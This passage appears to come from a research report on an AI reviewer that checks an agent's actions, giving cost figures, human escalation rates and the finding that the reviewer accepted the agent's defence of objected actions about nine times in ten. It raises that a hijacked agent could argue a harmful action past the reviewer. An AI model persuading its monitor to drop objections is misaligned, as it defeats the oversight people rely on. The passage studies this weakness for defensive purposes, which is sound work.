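With so few tasks, the small differences between the middle three rows could be due to chance. Review required about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens. Only 2.4% of reviewed actions ended in a disagreement that a human would have to settle, so this arrangement could greatly reduce how many requests a person sees.

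The reviewer initially judged about two thirds of the actions safe. When the agent defended an action the reviewer had objected to, the reviewer accepted it about nine times out of ten. Those objections may have been false alarms, since the tasks were ordinary. But a hijacked agent could also argue for its action, and the tests included no attacks, so they don't show how often the reviewer would accept it.
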